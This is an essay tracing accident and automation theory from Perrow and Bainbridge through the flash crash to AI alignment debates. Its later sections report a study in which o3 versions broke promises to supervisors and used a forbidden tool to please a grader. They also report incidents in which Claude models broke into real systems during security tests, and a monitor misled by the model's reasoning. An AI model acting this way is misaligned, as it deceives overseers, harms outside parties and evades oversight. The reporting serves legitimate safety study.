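The first row contains Perrow's dilemma. A tightly coupled system leaves no time for discussion, so people must obey at once, and only those at the top see the whole system. In a complex system, only the operators beside the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of faults, and they need freedom to try things. In *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopaedia article, Perrow called it difficult, "and perhaps impossible", for one organisation to be centralised and decentralised at the same time. He saw no clear solution short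 of redesigning the system, and thought society should abandon some systems, including nuclear power, because a failure could kill so many people.

The dilemma shows that no single arrangement suits every moment of an emergency, but an organisation might still switch between arrangements. For example, operators could follow a drilled routine for the first minute and then use their own judgement.

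### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automatic equipment, a possible remedy for operators misreading a crisis, could make their task harder. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they think people are unreliable, and leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator's job is then usually to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

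People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep looking for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Having operators keep a log does little to help, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. A control system may also hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until it can no longer do so. And if managers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, it is hard to see how a person could judge whether its decisions are right.

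Taking over is harder still, because skill fades without practice and an operator who has not been controlling the process does not know its present state. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency does not have that time, and needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. She warned that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have learned to run a plant by hand.

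Her remedies included simulators, a short spell of manual control in each shift, and machines that fail obviously. Where a fault leaves only seconds to respond, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said the plant should not be built. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

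The crash of Air France flight 447 in June 2009 fits her account closely. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that height, pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

However, automation can weaken people's skills and still reduce accidents. Suppose pilots must take over on one flight in 100 and fail once in 100 attempts, which gives one crash in 10,000 flights. If a better autopilot reduces takeovers to one flight in 10,000, but pilots become so out of practice that they fail one time in ten, crashes fall tenfold to one in 100,000 flights, even though each emergency is ten times as dangerous. Bainbridge showed why emergencies are likely to become more dangerous, but whether that outweighs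 the benefit of having fewer of them depends on the size of each change.

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her idea to the profession that studies operators. They argue that its standard remedies of training, procedures, design and automation can increase the problems they are meant to reduce.

### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that ran dangerous technologies with very few serious accidents. They chose American air traffic control, the electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*. Team members went to sea for days at a time, watched flight operations, interviewed people of all ranks and discussed their findings with officers.

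Perrow's dilemma seems likely to cause constant trouble on an aircraft carrier's deck. Aircraft land about a minute apart, a few metres from fuel, weapons and running engines, and much of the crew leaves every year. The researchers found that authority changed with the pace of work. In quiet periods the ship ran as a strict hierarchy. During busy flying, rank mattered less and people deferred to whoever knew most about the job. The crew had rehearsed fixed drills for certain emergencies. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could stop a landing. When a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck, aircraft in the air diverted to land bases until the crew found it. His superiors commended him at a ceremony the next day.

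Several people also checked each important step. For instance, crew in different parts of the ship confirmed the setting of the cable that stops a landing aircraft, because the setting has to match the aircraft's weight. In air traffic control, colleagues gathered behind a controller whose screen was getting crowded and watched for anything he missed.

This is good evidence that one organisation can be both centralised and decentralised by alternating between the two. It is weaker evidence about the worst systems on Perrow's chart, since a pilot who cannot land can usually circle, refuel in the air or fly ashore. Perrow pointed out that separation rules and narrow routes had loosened the coupling of air traffic too. Carrier crews also practise their task many times a day, whereas a reactor operator may never see a valve stick open.

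The team had picked organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed, so it could not show that the practices it observed made them safe. Roberts also defined high reliability generously. She counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not, which meant that a near miss counted as a success. La Porte and Rochlin denied that they had a theory opposed to Perrow's or had promised freedom from accidents. They said they had described what some unusual organisations did.

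### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan did treat the two accounts as rivals. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he worked out what each implied about the American nuclear forces, then searched military archives and interviewed officers. He chose a case that favoured the optimists. Nobody had set off a nuclear weapon by accident, the leaders cared about safety, and they had plenty of money for backups and training. If Perrow was right, the files should still contain many dangerous incidents, in places where nobody had thought to look.

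Scott Sagan found near-accidents in the history of American nuclear forces. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field, in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the order for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots knew that there would be no practice alerts that week, so they assumed that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

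In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed on the ice near Thule, in Greenland. It was there as a safety measure, so that if the early-warning radar at Thule went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed the radar or a cable had merely broken. If the aircraft had hit the base and one of its bombs had exploded, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent together, which was what commanders expected to see at the start of an attack.

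The crash illustrates how a backup can fail. If a radar and the aircraft checking it each fail independently once in 100 trials, both fail together once in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that disables both, the figure rises to 11 in 10,000, and nearly all of that risk comes from the shared event, which the designers did not count.

Sagan also found that people learned less from such incidents than the optimists supposed. Local commanders hid mistakes or blamed individuals, and senior officers defended the system's reputation. Perrow welcomed the way Sagan added group interests to his theory.

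Sagan judged that the evidence favoured Perrow, and it does show that a good safety record can conceal close calls. But none of the incidents led to a nuclear explosion or a war. One can read them, like the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, as near disasters or as proof that the safeguards had enough layers. Choosing between these readings would require knowing how likely the next layer was to fail, which the archives do not record.

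### Vaughan on the *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. Cold had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Most people concluded that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule.

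The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had followed the rules, though she had begun her research expecting to find that they had broken them. She spent years studying NASA's documents and the investigators' transcripts and conducting her own interviews. Engineers had first found gas damage to an O-ring in 1981, calculated that the ring had a margin of safety, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they repeated the process, each time comparing the damage with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. No single step was large, and outsiders saw the whole series only after the disaster.

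On the evening before the launch, the same procedures hindered the engineers. NASA expected quantitative evidence, and the engineers could not prove that cold caused the damage, since one of the damaged rings had flown on a warm day. They had the data but had not arranged it to show the pattern. The presidential commission later pointed out that all four launches below 66°F had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold launches would be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300.

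Some of the evidence fits Vaughan's account less well. Before Thiokol's managers changed their advice, one of them told a colleague to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, which suggests he knew the two roles pointed to different answers. But her theory fits a later accident well. NASA had also come to accept that foam from the shuttle's fuel tank hit the spacecraft during launches, and in 2003 damage from such a strike destroyed *Columbia* and killed its crew.

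*Challenger* was not a system accident in Perrow's sense, because a known part failed in a way that engineers had warned about. Perrow thought the disaster clearly avoidable. Vaughan describes a different way to lose control, in which people understand the equipment fairly well but keep adjusting their idea of what is safe to fit how it performs. This resembles what Winner called reverse adaptation.

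### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Perrow's 2001 article suggested global financial markets as a possible recent addition to the list of risky systems. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the two market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the episode in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September.

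Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies. The company set a program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The report did not name the company, but CNN Money (2010) noted that it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, which said it had not meant to disrupt the market.

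| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling, partly to high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second |
| 2:41–2:44 | These traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up, and the price falls 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but end up with only about 200 more, and the price falls another 1.7% |
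| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer automatically halts trading in the contract for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most share prices are back to normal |

The program sold 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, as if heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed contracts around until the volume reached 20,000, it would sell 1,800, although no new investor had arrived. This positive feedback can sustain itself if each contract sold leads to more than about eleven further trades, since 9 per cent of eleven is about one. In those worst 14 seconds, the fast traders made some 135 trades for every contract they kept.

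The exchange's five-second pause gave buyers time to return, but the safety stops at many trading firms had the opposite effect. These firms, which normally stood ready to buy and sell shares, had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far. When the systems stopped together, some shares had no real buyers left, and orders to sell at any price were filled by placeholder bids of a cent. Over 20,000 trades went through at least 60 per cent away from earlier prices, some at a cent and others at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

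The single large order cannot fully explain the crash. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the more than 80,000 that long-term investors sold in total, and it sold most of the rest while prices were rising. According to Encyclopedia.pub, American prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao in 2015 with fraud and manipulation, including placing thousands of sham orders shortly before the crash. He later pleaded guilty to some of the charges, but by the prosecutors' account he had turned his program off a few minutes before the steepest fall.

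The crash looks like a system accident, because each program did roughly what its owner had told it to do, yet together they produced prices that hardly anyone wanted. But the fund company had chosen to sell without regard to price or time. In a similar earlier sale, made partly by hand, it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with 20 minutes this time. One could therefore call the crash a management error instead of a system accident in Perrow's sense.

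### Whether Perrow's thesis can be refuted

In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), Perrow recalled that in 1984 he had expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but he counted neither as a normal accident. He defined a normal accident as one caused by unexpected interactions even though "everyone tries very hard to play safe". He blamed management for both disasters, as well as for Bhopal, the *Exxon Valdez* and BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

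By this definition, even Three Mile Island is a doubtful case. Perrow reported in 1981 that the plant had taken three auxiliary feedwater pumps out of service two weeks before the accident, in violation of federal regulations. Twenty years later he wrote that people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He held that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had. Investigators almost always find that somebody was careless, so a theory that applies only when nobody was careless can seldom be tested.

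The word "inevitable" causes a similar difficulty. If a theory calls accidents inevitable but gives no rate, no period without accidents can refute it. The 1981 article gave a rate of about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American plants in five years, but it did not define a near accident precisely enough for anyone to check the prediction.

American commercial reactors had run for roughly 450 reactor-years when one at Three Mile Island melted down. At that rate, there would have been about ten more meltdowns in the 4,500 or so reactor-years since, but there have been none. One accident is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but such a long gap makes it likely that the plants became safer. The NRC credits changes that include better instruments, new operator training and at least two resident inspectors at every plant. The worldwide record is worse, with three major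 accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 20,000 reactor-years. With some 440 reactors running, that is one every fifteen years.

Aviation is the clearest evidence against Perrow's pessimism, because aircraft are complex and tightly coupled on his chart. In 2001 he wrote that the growth of air travel "guarantees catastrophic accidents on a monthly basis". According to the statistician Arnold Barnett, a passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 750,000 boardings in 1978–87 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Investigators had thousands of flights a day to learn from, and the industry spread what they learned. Nuclear engineers have far fewer accidents to study, and nuclear war planners have none.

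The thesis can be tested when it is stated as a comparison. If Perrow is right, the more complex and tightly coupled plants of a given kind should have more accidents. Frank Wolf and Eli Berniker measured both properties in refineries and chemical plants, and Perrow took their results as support. But a more complex plant usually has more pipes and valves that can leak, so more accidents need not mean that failures interacted in unexpected ways.

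Perrow also reported evidence against his expectations. When computers reached the year 2000, many small systems failed, but the failures stayed separate, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. He also thought that catastrophes need an unlucky combination of circumstances even after control is lost. An American government study found 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have caused a disaster like Bhopal, where thousands died, but the wind, the warning or the distance from people's homes was more favourable.

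Perrow's account of how small faults can combine holds up best, along with his advice to build in slack, which the five-second halt in Chicago followed. His claim that such combinations make disaster unavoidable is much less well supported. By his own account, most of the catastrophes he discussed after 1984 had a simpler cause. At Fukushima, the operating company had heard about the danger from earthquakes and tsunamis and chose to ignore it.

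## The old arguments applied to artificial intelligence, 2000–2026

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to make paper clips, and which turned the earth and then parts of space into paper-clip factories. His example resembles Wiener's bottle factory, except that the machine is as intelligent as the one Good described and no owner can halt production when the warehouse is full. As learning machines improved over the next fifteen years, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) returned to Wiener's work, mostly to one sentence from 1960.

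*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens by quoting Wiener's advice to be sure of a machine's purpose. The quotation leaves out the middle of his sentence, where he explains that the machine may act too fast and irrevocably for people to step in. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) prints the sentence in full.

### Russell's uncertain machine

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had co-written a standard textbook on AI, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that his field had defined its aim badly from the start. Researchers called a machine intelligent if it was good at achieving its objectives, and left people to supply the objectives. Russell wanted to judge machines instead by how well they achieve people's objectives. Because those objectives are in people's heads, such a machine can never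 be certain what they are.

Russell thought machines were more likely to cause trouble because their objective left something out than because they turned against people of their own accord. In an essay for OpenMind, he called spontaneously evil machine consciousness "vanishingly unlikely". He told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that someone who asks for coffee would not want their bank account emptied to get it, but a machine whose sole objective is coffee has no reason to leave the account alone.

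Russell's real-life example was the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its objective is to get clicks, and he argued that it does this partly by making users' views more extreme, because people with more extreme views click more predictably. He blamed it for a resurgence of fascism, but the evidence for so large an effect is poor. In experiments that Andrew Guess and colleagues published in 2023, showing Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order for three months, instead of in the order the software chose, hardly changed their political attitudes. But three months in the middle of an election may be too short to show a slow effect.

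The 2016 paper turns Russell's idea into a game between a human and a robot. Both score according to the human's preferences, which only the human knows. In one example, they make paper clips, each worth θ to the human, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paper clips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose a human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If the human makes two staples, they score 1.02, but a robot that sees them may infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, which score 45.9. If the human makes one of each, they score 1.00, and the robot can infer that the human is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, which score 50. Making one of each therefore loses the human 0.02 at first but gains 4.1 from the robot's work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that people who act as if no robot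 were watching do not, in general, teach it as well as they could.

Wiener had told people to get the purpose right before they started the machine. Russell added a way for the machine to keep learning the purpose after it starts, which affects whether it will let people switch it off. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, reported that a robot unsure of human preferences has no reason to prevent people from switching it off. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to the human if it is good and −10 if it is bad. The robot can carry it out, switch itself off for a score of 0, or let the human decide.

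| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Average score if it acts at once | Average score if a human who never errs decides | Human error rate above which the robot does better to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An unsure robot gains by asking even a fairly careless person, but a more confident robot gains only if the person is nearly always right, and a certain one gains nothing. The safeguard therefore weakens as the machine learns, which is harmless if it has learned correctly but dangerous if it is confidently wrong. The safeguard also assumes that the person has time to decide, the condition in the missing part of Wiener's sentence.

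Russell himself listed further difficulties. People act irrationally, so a machine that watched someone lose at chess might infer that they wanted to lose. Preferences differ between people and change over time, and a machine might change them to make them easier to satisfy. Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), added that people's intentions may be faulty even when they express them clearly. Russell was least hopeful about enforcement, since someone could always build a machine without the safeguards, much as people still write malicious software.

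### Pinker's reply to the prophets

*Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of essays by 25 contributors edited by John Brockman, takes Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* as its starting point. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker found a conflict between two of the book's themes, the defence of an open society and the fear of runaway technology. Wiener had described laws, customs and the press as channels of feedback that let a society correct itself. If those channels work, Pinker argued, the society can also control its machines, so people who defend an open society have less reason to fear runaway technology.

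Pinker supported this with history, noting that governments with only quills and inkwells burned heretics and guillotined philosophers, while the most technologically advanced countries now score highest for democracy and human rights. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum had warned Pinker's graduate class not to work on speech recognition because, he said, its only conceivable use was government surveillance. Pinker also noted that death rates from accidents in industry, transport and the home had fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as engineers and governments learned from the statistics.

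The accident figures are good evidence that societies can make technology safer when failures are frequent and survivable, but weaker evidence about failures that are rare and enormous, as the comparison between aviation and nuclear power suggests. The argument about repression shows that technology does not produce tyranny by itself, but does not settle whether it makes an existing tyranny easier to maintain.

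Pinker thought the fear that a machine will take its orders too literally was self-refuting. It requires engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. He saw working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals as part of intelligence, so he thought a machine that lacked these abilities would be too stupid to be dangerous.

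Pinker's claim that AI systems could handle only narrow problems that needed no step-by-step reasoning is out of date, because the systems researchers tested in 2026 reason in steps and work unaided for hours. His two premises do not depend on that claim, and experience in 2026 is relevant to both.

### A score in place of a purpose

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more text. Current models can also write software and operate computers. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a substitute for what the developers want, as points in a war game are a substitute for the national interest.

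A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They work at the company OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety. Their method was as follows:

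1. They had a language model write thousands of invented memos, articles and reports, which described graders as wanting one thing and users or company leaders as wanting the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model under study on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks. If the copies behaved differently, beliefs about who wanted what must have made the difference, and the researchers could see whose wishes the model followed.

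The researchers used invented documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. They first tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leaders, and in most cases it correctly identified which group the model had been trained to please. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

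The researchers then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leaders want honesty | Documents say the grader rewards honesty and leaders want the task finished |
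|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The change of documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late. The late version's 87 per cent rate of broken promises was close to its ordinary behaviour, since it broke its promise about as often before seeing any of the documents. It became honest when it believed that honesty would score well.

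Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports. They also tested trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. The grader's influence again rose during training, though the strength of the trend varied between sets. The balance between users, leaders and European law, which the researchers had included as a control, changed little.

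This is a small, real case of what Wiener called a nominal victory on points. It also counters Pinker's second premise. In one attempt, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model recalled that the company's leaders regarded any broken promise as a failure. It then reasoned that the tests would fail unless it used the forbidden tool, and it used the tool. The model understood what the leaders wanted but still pursued the score, which shows that a machine can be good at interpreting intentions without acting on them.

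The result also goes beyond Wiener's warning. He expected the wrong purpose to be in the rules, where a careful reader might find it before starting the machine, but nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule telling the model to please its grader. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that anyone who could describe the right reward could simply program it into a machine. This is doubtful for a trained model, because a model with another aim, such as pleasing the grader, can score as high as one with the intended aim.

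The evidence for a rising trend comes from one training run of one model, on short tasks, and OpenAI never released these versions to the public. The method also needed a lot of adjustment to work, so finding nothing in another model would prove little. But two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat on tests provide some independent support. With that training, the grader's influence on programming style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

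### Stopping a machine in time

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model's task in each test was to find a secret hidden on a practice network. The instructions described the network as a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. One model published harmful software in a public library of programs, and 15 outside systems ran it.

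On 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar case, Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found all three of these incidents, the earliest from April. Neither of the two affected organisations it reached had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January.

The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so people had time to stop the machines. The operators could have ended a run at any time but did not know that they should, like Wiener's patient whose muscles work but send no signals back. In one case an automatic check did better, when the public library's own security system removed the harmful software in under an hour.

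Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that their targets were part of a simulation. It revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. For that report, its researchers restarted the models from various points in the records, changed the evidence they were given, and checked whether they acted differently.

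The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, which saw the same computer output without the history of the task, were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on, but found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they had done.

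Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring programs would have caught the incidents. New monitors that can halt a run caught the behaviour reliably. Another new monitor, which reviews the records afterwards and also reads a model's written reasoning, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Max Weber's minister had the same trouble with officials who knew more than he did. A supervisor who relies on a subordinate's account may do worse than one who looks only at the subordinate's actions.

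Part of the cause was an ordinary management decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that some tasks are impossible. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and the company chose that one. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. This fits Seymour Melman's advice to look for the people who made the decision.

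These findings come from Anthropic's investigation of its own products, though it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for a separate investigation. All four incidents happened in tests that one partner had built, with the usual safeguards deliberately turned off. When Anthropic recreated the worst incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly saying that the situation was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real one.

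Pinker's first premise was that engineers would test a powerful AI before trusting it with anything. Engineers did run tests, but the harm happened during them. However, Anthropic then searched 481 million records for similar cases, published its findings and added new monitors, which is the kind of social feedback Pinker had in mind. This response came months after the event, which was soon enough because the damage was limited.

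### Companies as machines with bad goals

Some writers thought that people who feared a machine with a bad goal had overlooked that their own employers already behaved like one. In December 2017 the American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang published an essay in *BuzzFeed News* about Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the world with strawberry fields. Chiang replied that technology companies already pursued growth in that way, and that their executives imagined AI as resembling their own firms. He thought such an AI and such a company both lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a goal makes sense. Employees have this ability, but the market does not reward a company for using it.

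In the same month the British novelist Charles Stross told a congress of hackers in Leipzig that corporations were old, very slow AIs, and that their history was a good guide to what faster ones might do. The political theorist David Runciman made the comparison at greater length in *The Handover* (2023). He started from Thomas Hobbes's description of the state as an artificial man. States and corporations outlive their members, take on debts, and reach decisions that no member would have reached alone. Runciman thought people had handed over much control to these artificial agents long before computers, and had grown much richer as a result. He asked whether states and corporations will go on working for people now that there are thinking machines too.

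*The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), by the British writer and former bank analyst Dan Davies, drew directly on cybernetics, mainly through Stafford Beer, a management consultant who had applied Wiener's ideas to companies. Davies described "accountability sinks", arrangements in which a rulebook determines the decision and nobody who meets the public can change it. In 1999, for example, airline staff at Schiphol airport in Amsterdam put 440 squirrels through a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers and the rules required staff to destroy them. Hannah Arendt had called this "rule by nobody". Davies added that when a complaint reaches only people without authority, the controller never gets the feedback.

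The comparison between companies and machines works best when the fault is a wrong purpose. The employment officials who invented placements when their office counted them did much the same as a model that breaks a promise to pass a test. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this connection too, citing a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr on the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. But they also pointed out that an employer must deal with employees' own desires as well as explain the job. They thought a machine had no such desires and went wrong only because it lacked information about what people want. The experiments with o3 make this difference smaller, since training gave that model a leaning its developers had not intended.

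Companies are also easier to stop because people run them. Staff can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, a court can dissolve the firm, and most decisions take weeks. Companies also pursue a single goal less steadily than Chiang and Stross suggested. The Tennessee Valley Authority changed course as its directors bargained with local allies, and Michel Crozier saw officials keep useless rules because the rules gave them something to bargain with. Neither Chiang nor Stross set out to measure how often companies behave like the strawberry machine, and their argument relies mainly on well-chosen examples.

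An organisation staffed by AI might lose some of these brakes. In Oliver Williamson's model, if each of six levels carries out 90 per cent of its orders, 53 per cent of the leader's intention survives. If the levels were staffed by copies of one program and each carried out 99 per cent, 94 per cent would survive, and firms could grow much larger. But copies may also share the same blind spots. The monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning misled was also a Claude model.

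Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reversed the comparison in *Science* in 2025. They argued that people should see large AI models as social technologies, like markets and bureaucracies, rather than as minds in the making. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number. A bureaucracy condenses people's lives into categories that an office can handle. A language model condenses what people have written into something others can use. All three lose detail, and societies have had to build other institutions to limit the damage. Evans had earlier argued, with Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues in *How AI Fails Us*, that the usual picture of AI treats intelligence as autonomous when it is social, and tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite.

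This view is useful because it raises questions about who owns a model, whose work it draws on, and whose details it leaves out. It fits a model that answers questions better than one that acts, because a model that acts, unlike a price, can spend 34 hours looking for a way round an obstacle. The incidents of 2026 involved both an organisation, which set the task and failed to monitor it, and a program, which chose the steps.

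### Institutions that stop needing people

Russell had also worried about machines that serve people too well. In 2022 Russell recalled E. M. Forster's story of people who can no longer repair the machine that feeds them, and described a humanity slowly growing feeble as machines take over the running of civilisation. Jan Kulveit and colleagues went further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argued that people could lose their influence over society even if no AI disobeys and no single invention changes everything. Their argument runs as follows:

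1. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on.
2. AI can do more and more of this work, and competition pushes each firm and government to use it. One that holds back falls behind.
3. As institutions come to need people less, people have less power to make those institutions respond to them.
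4. The losses reinforce one another. Firms that run on AI gain money with which to influence governments, for instance, and people have less left with which to resist.

A strike shows how the third step works. If workers produce 60 per cent of a country's output, a general strike stops that 60 per cent, and the government has to negotiate. If they produce 5 per cent, the government can wait for the strike to end. The second step is an example of Garrett Hardin's tragedy of the commons, since each employer gains by replacing workers while the loss of influence falls on everyone.

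Weber had cited slaves to show that being needed does not by itself give people power. *Gradual Disempowerment* depends only on the weaker claim that people whom nobody needs find it hard to keep power, so Weber's point does not refute it. Oil states offer a partial test of this claim, because a government funded by oil needs little from its citizens. Many such governments are autocratic and unresponsive. Norway is an exception, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil in 1969. Pensioners are another awkward case, because they do little paid work, yet governments compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway and pensioners both depend on a society in which most adults still work and pay tax.

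*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one route to such an outcome, in which AI spreads, displaces people from paid work, and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. Because no single system or event is to blame, much of the paper's remedy lies in how society absorbs AI and in making sure that people's needs are met. This would prevent poverty, but it would not address everything that worried Kulveit and colleagues, because people who live on an allowance can be comfortable and still have no say in its size.

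*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) replies directly to *Gradual Disempowerment*. It criticises that paper and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. This is a real weakness, because building AI takes enormous investment and investors expect customers. If millions of people lost their wages, sales might fall and voters might revolt, and either could halt the process long before its end. But a backlash would have to come while people's votes and bargaining power still count, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people are losing both.

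### The pace of institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on how slowly institutions change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that it would spread through the economy over decades, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which rejects both the expectation that a superintelligence will remake society and the wish to keep things as they are. The three accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving fast. They take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a widening gap between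 AI's performance on tasks whose results can be checked and its performance on open-ended ones.

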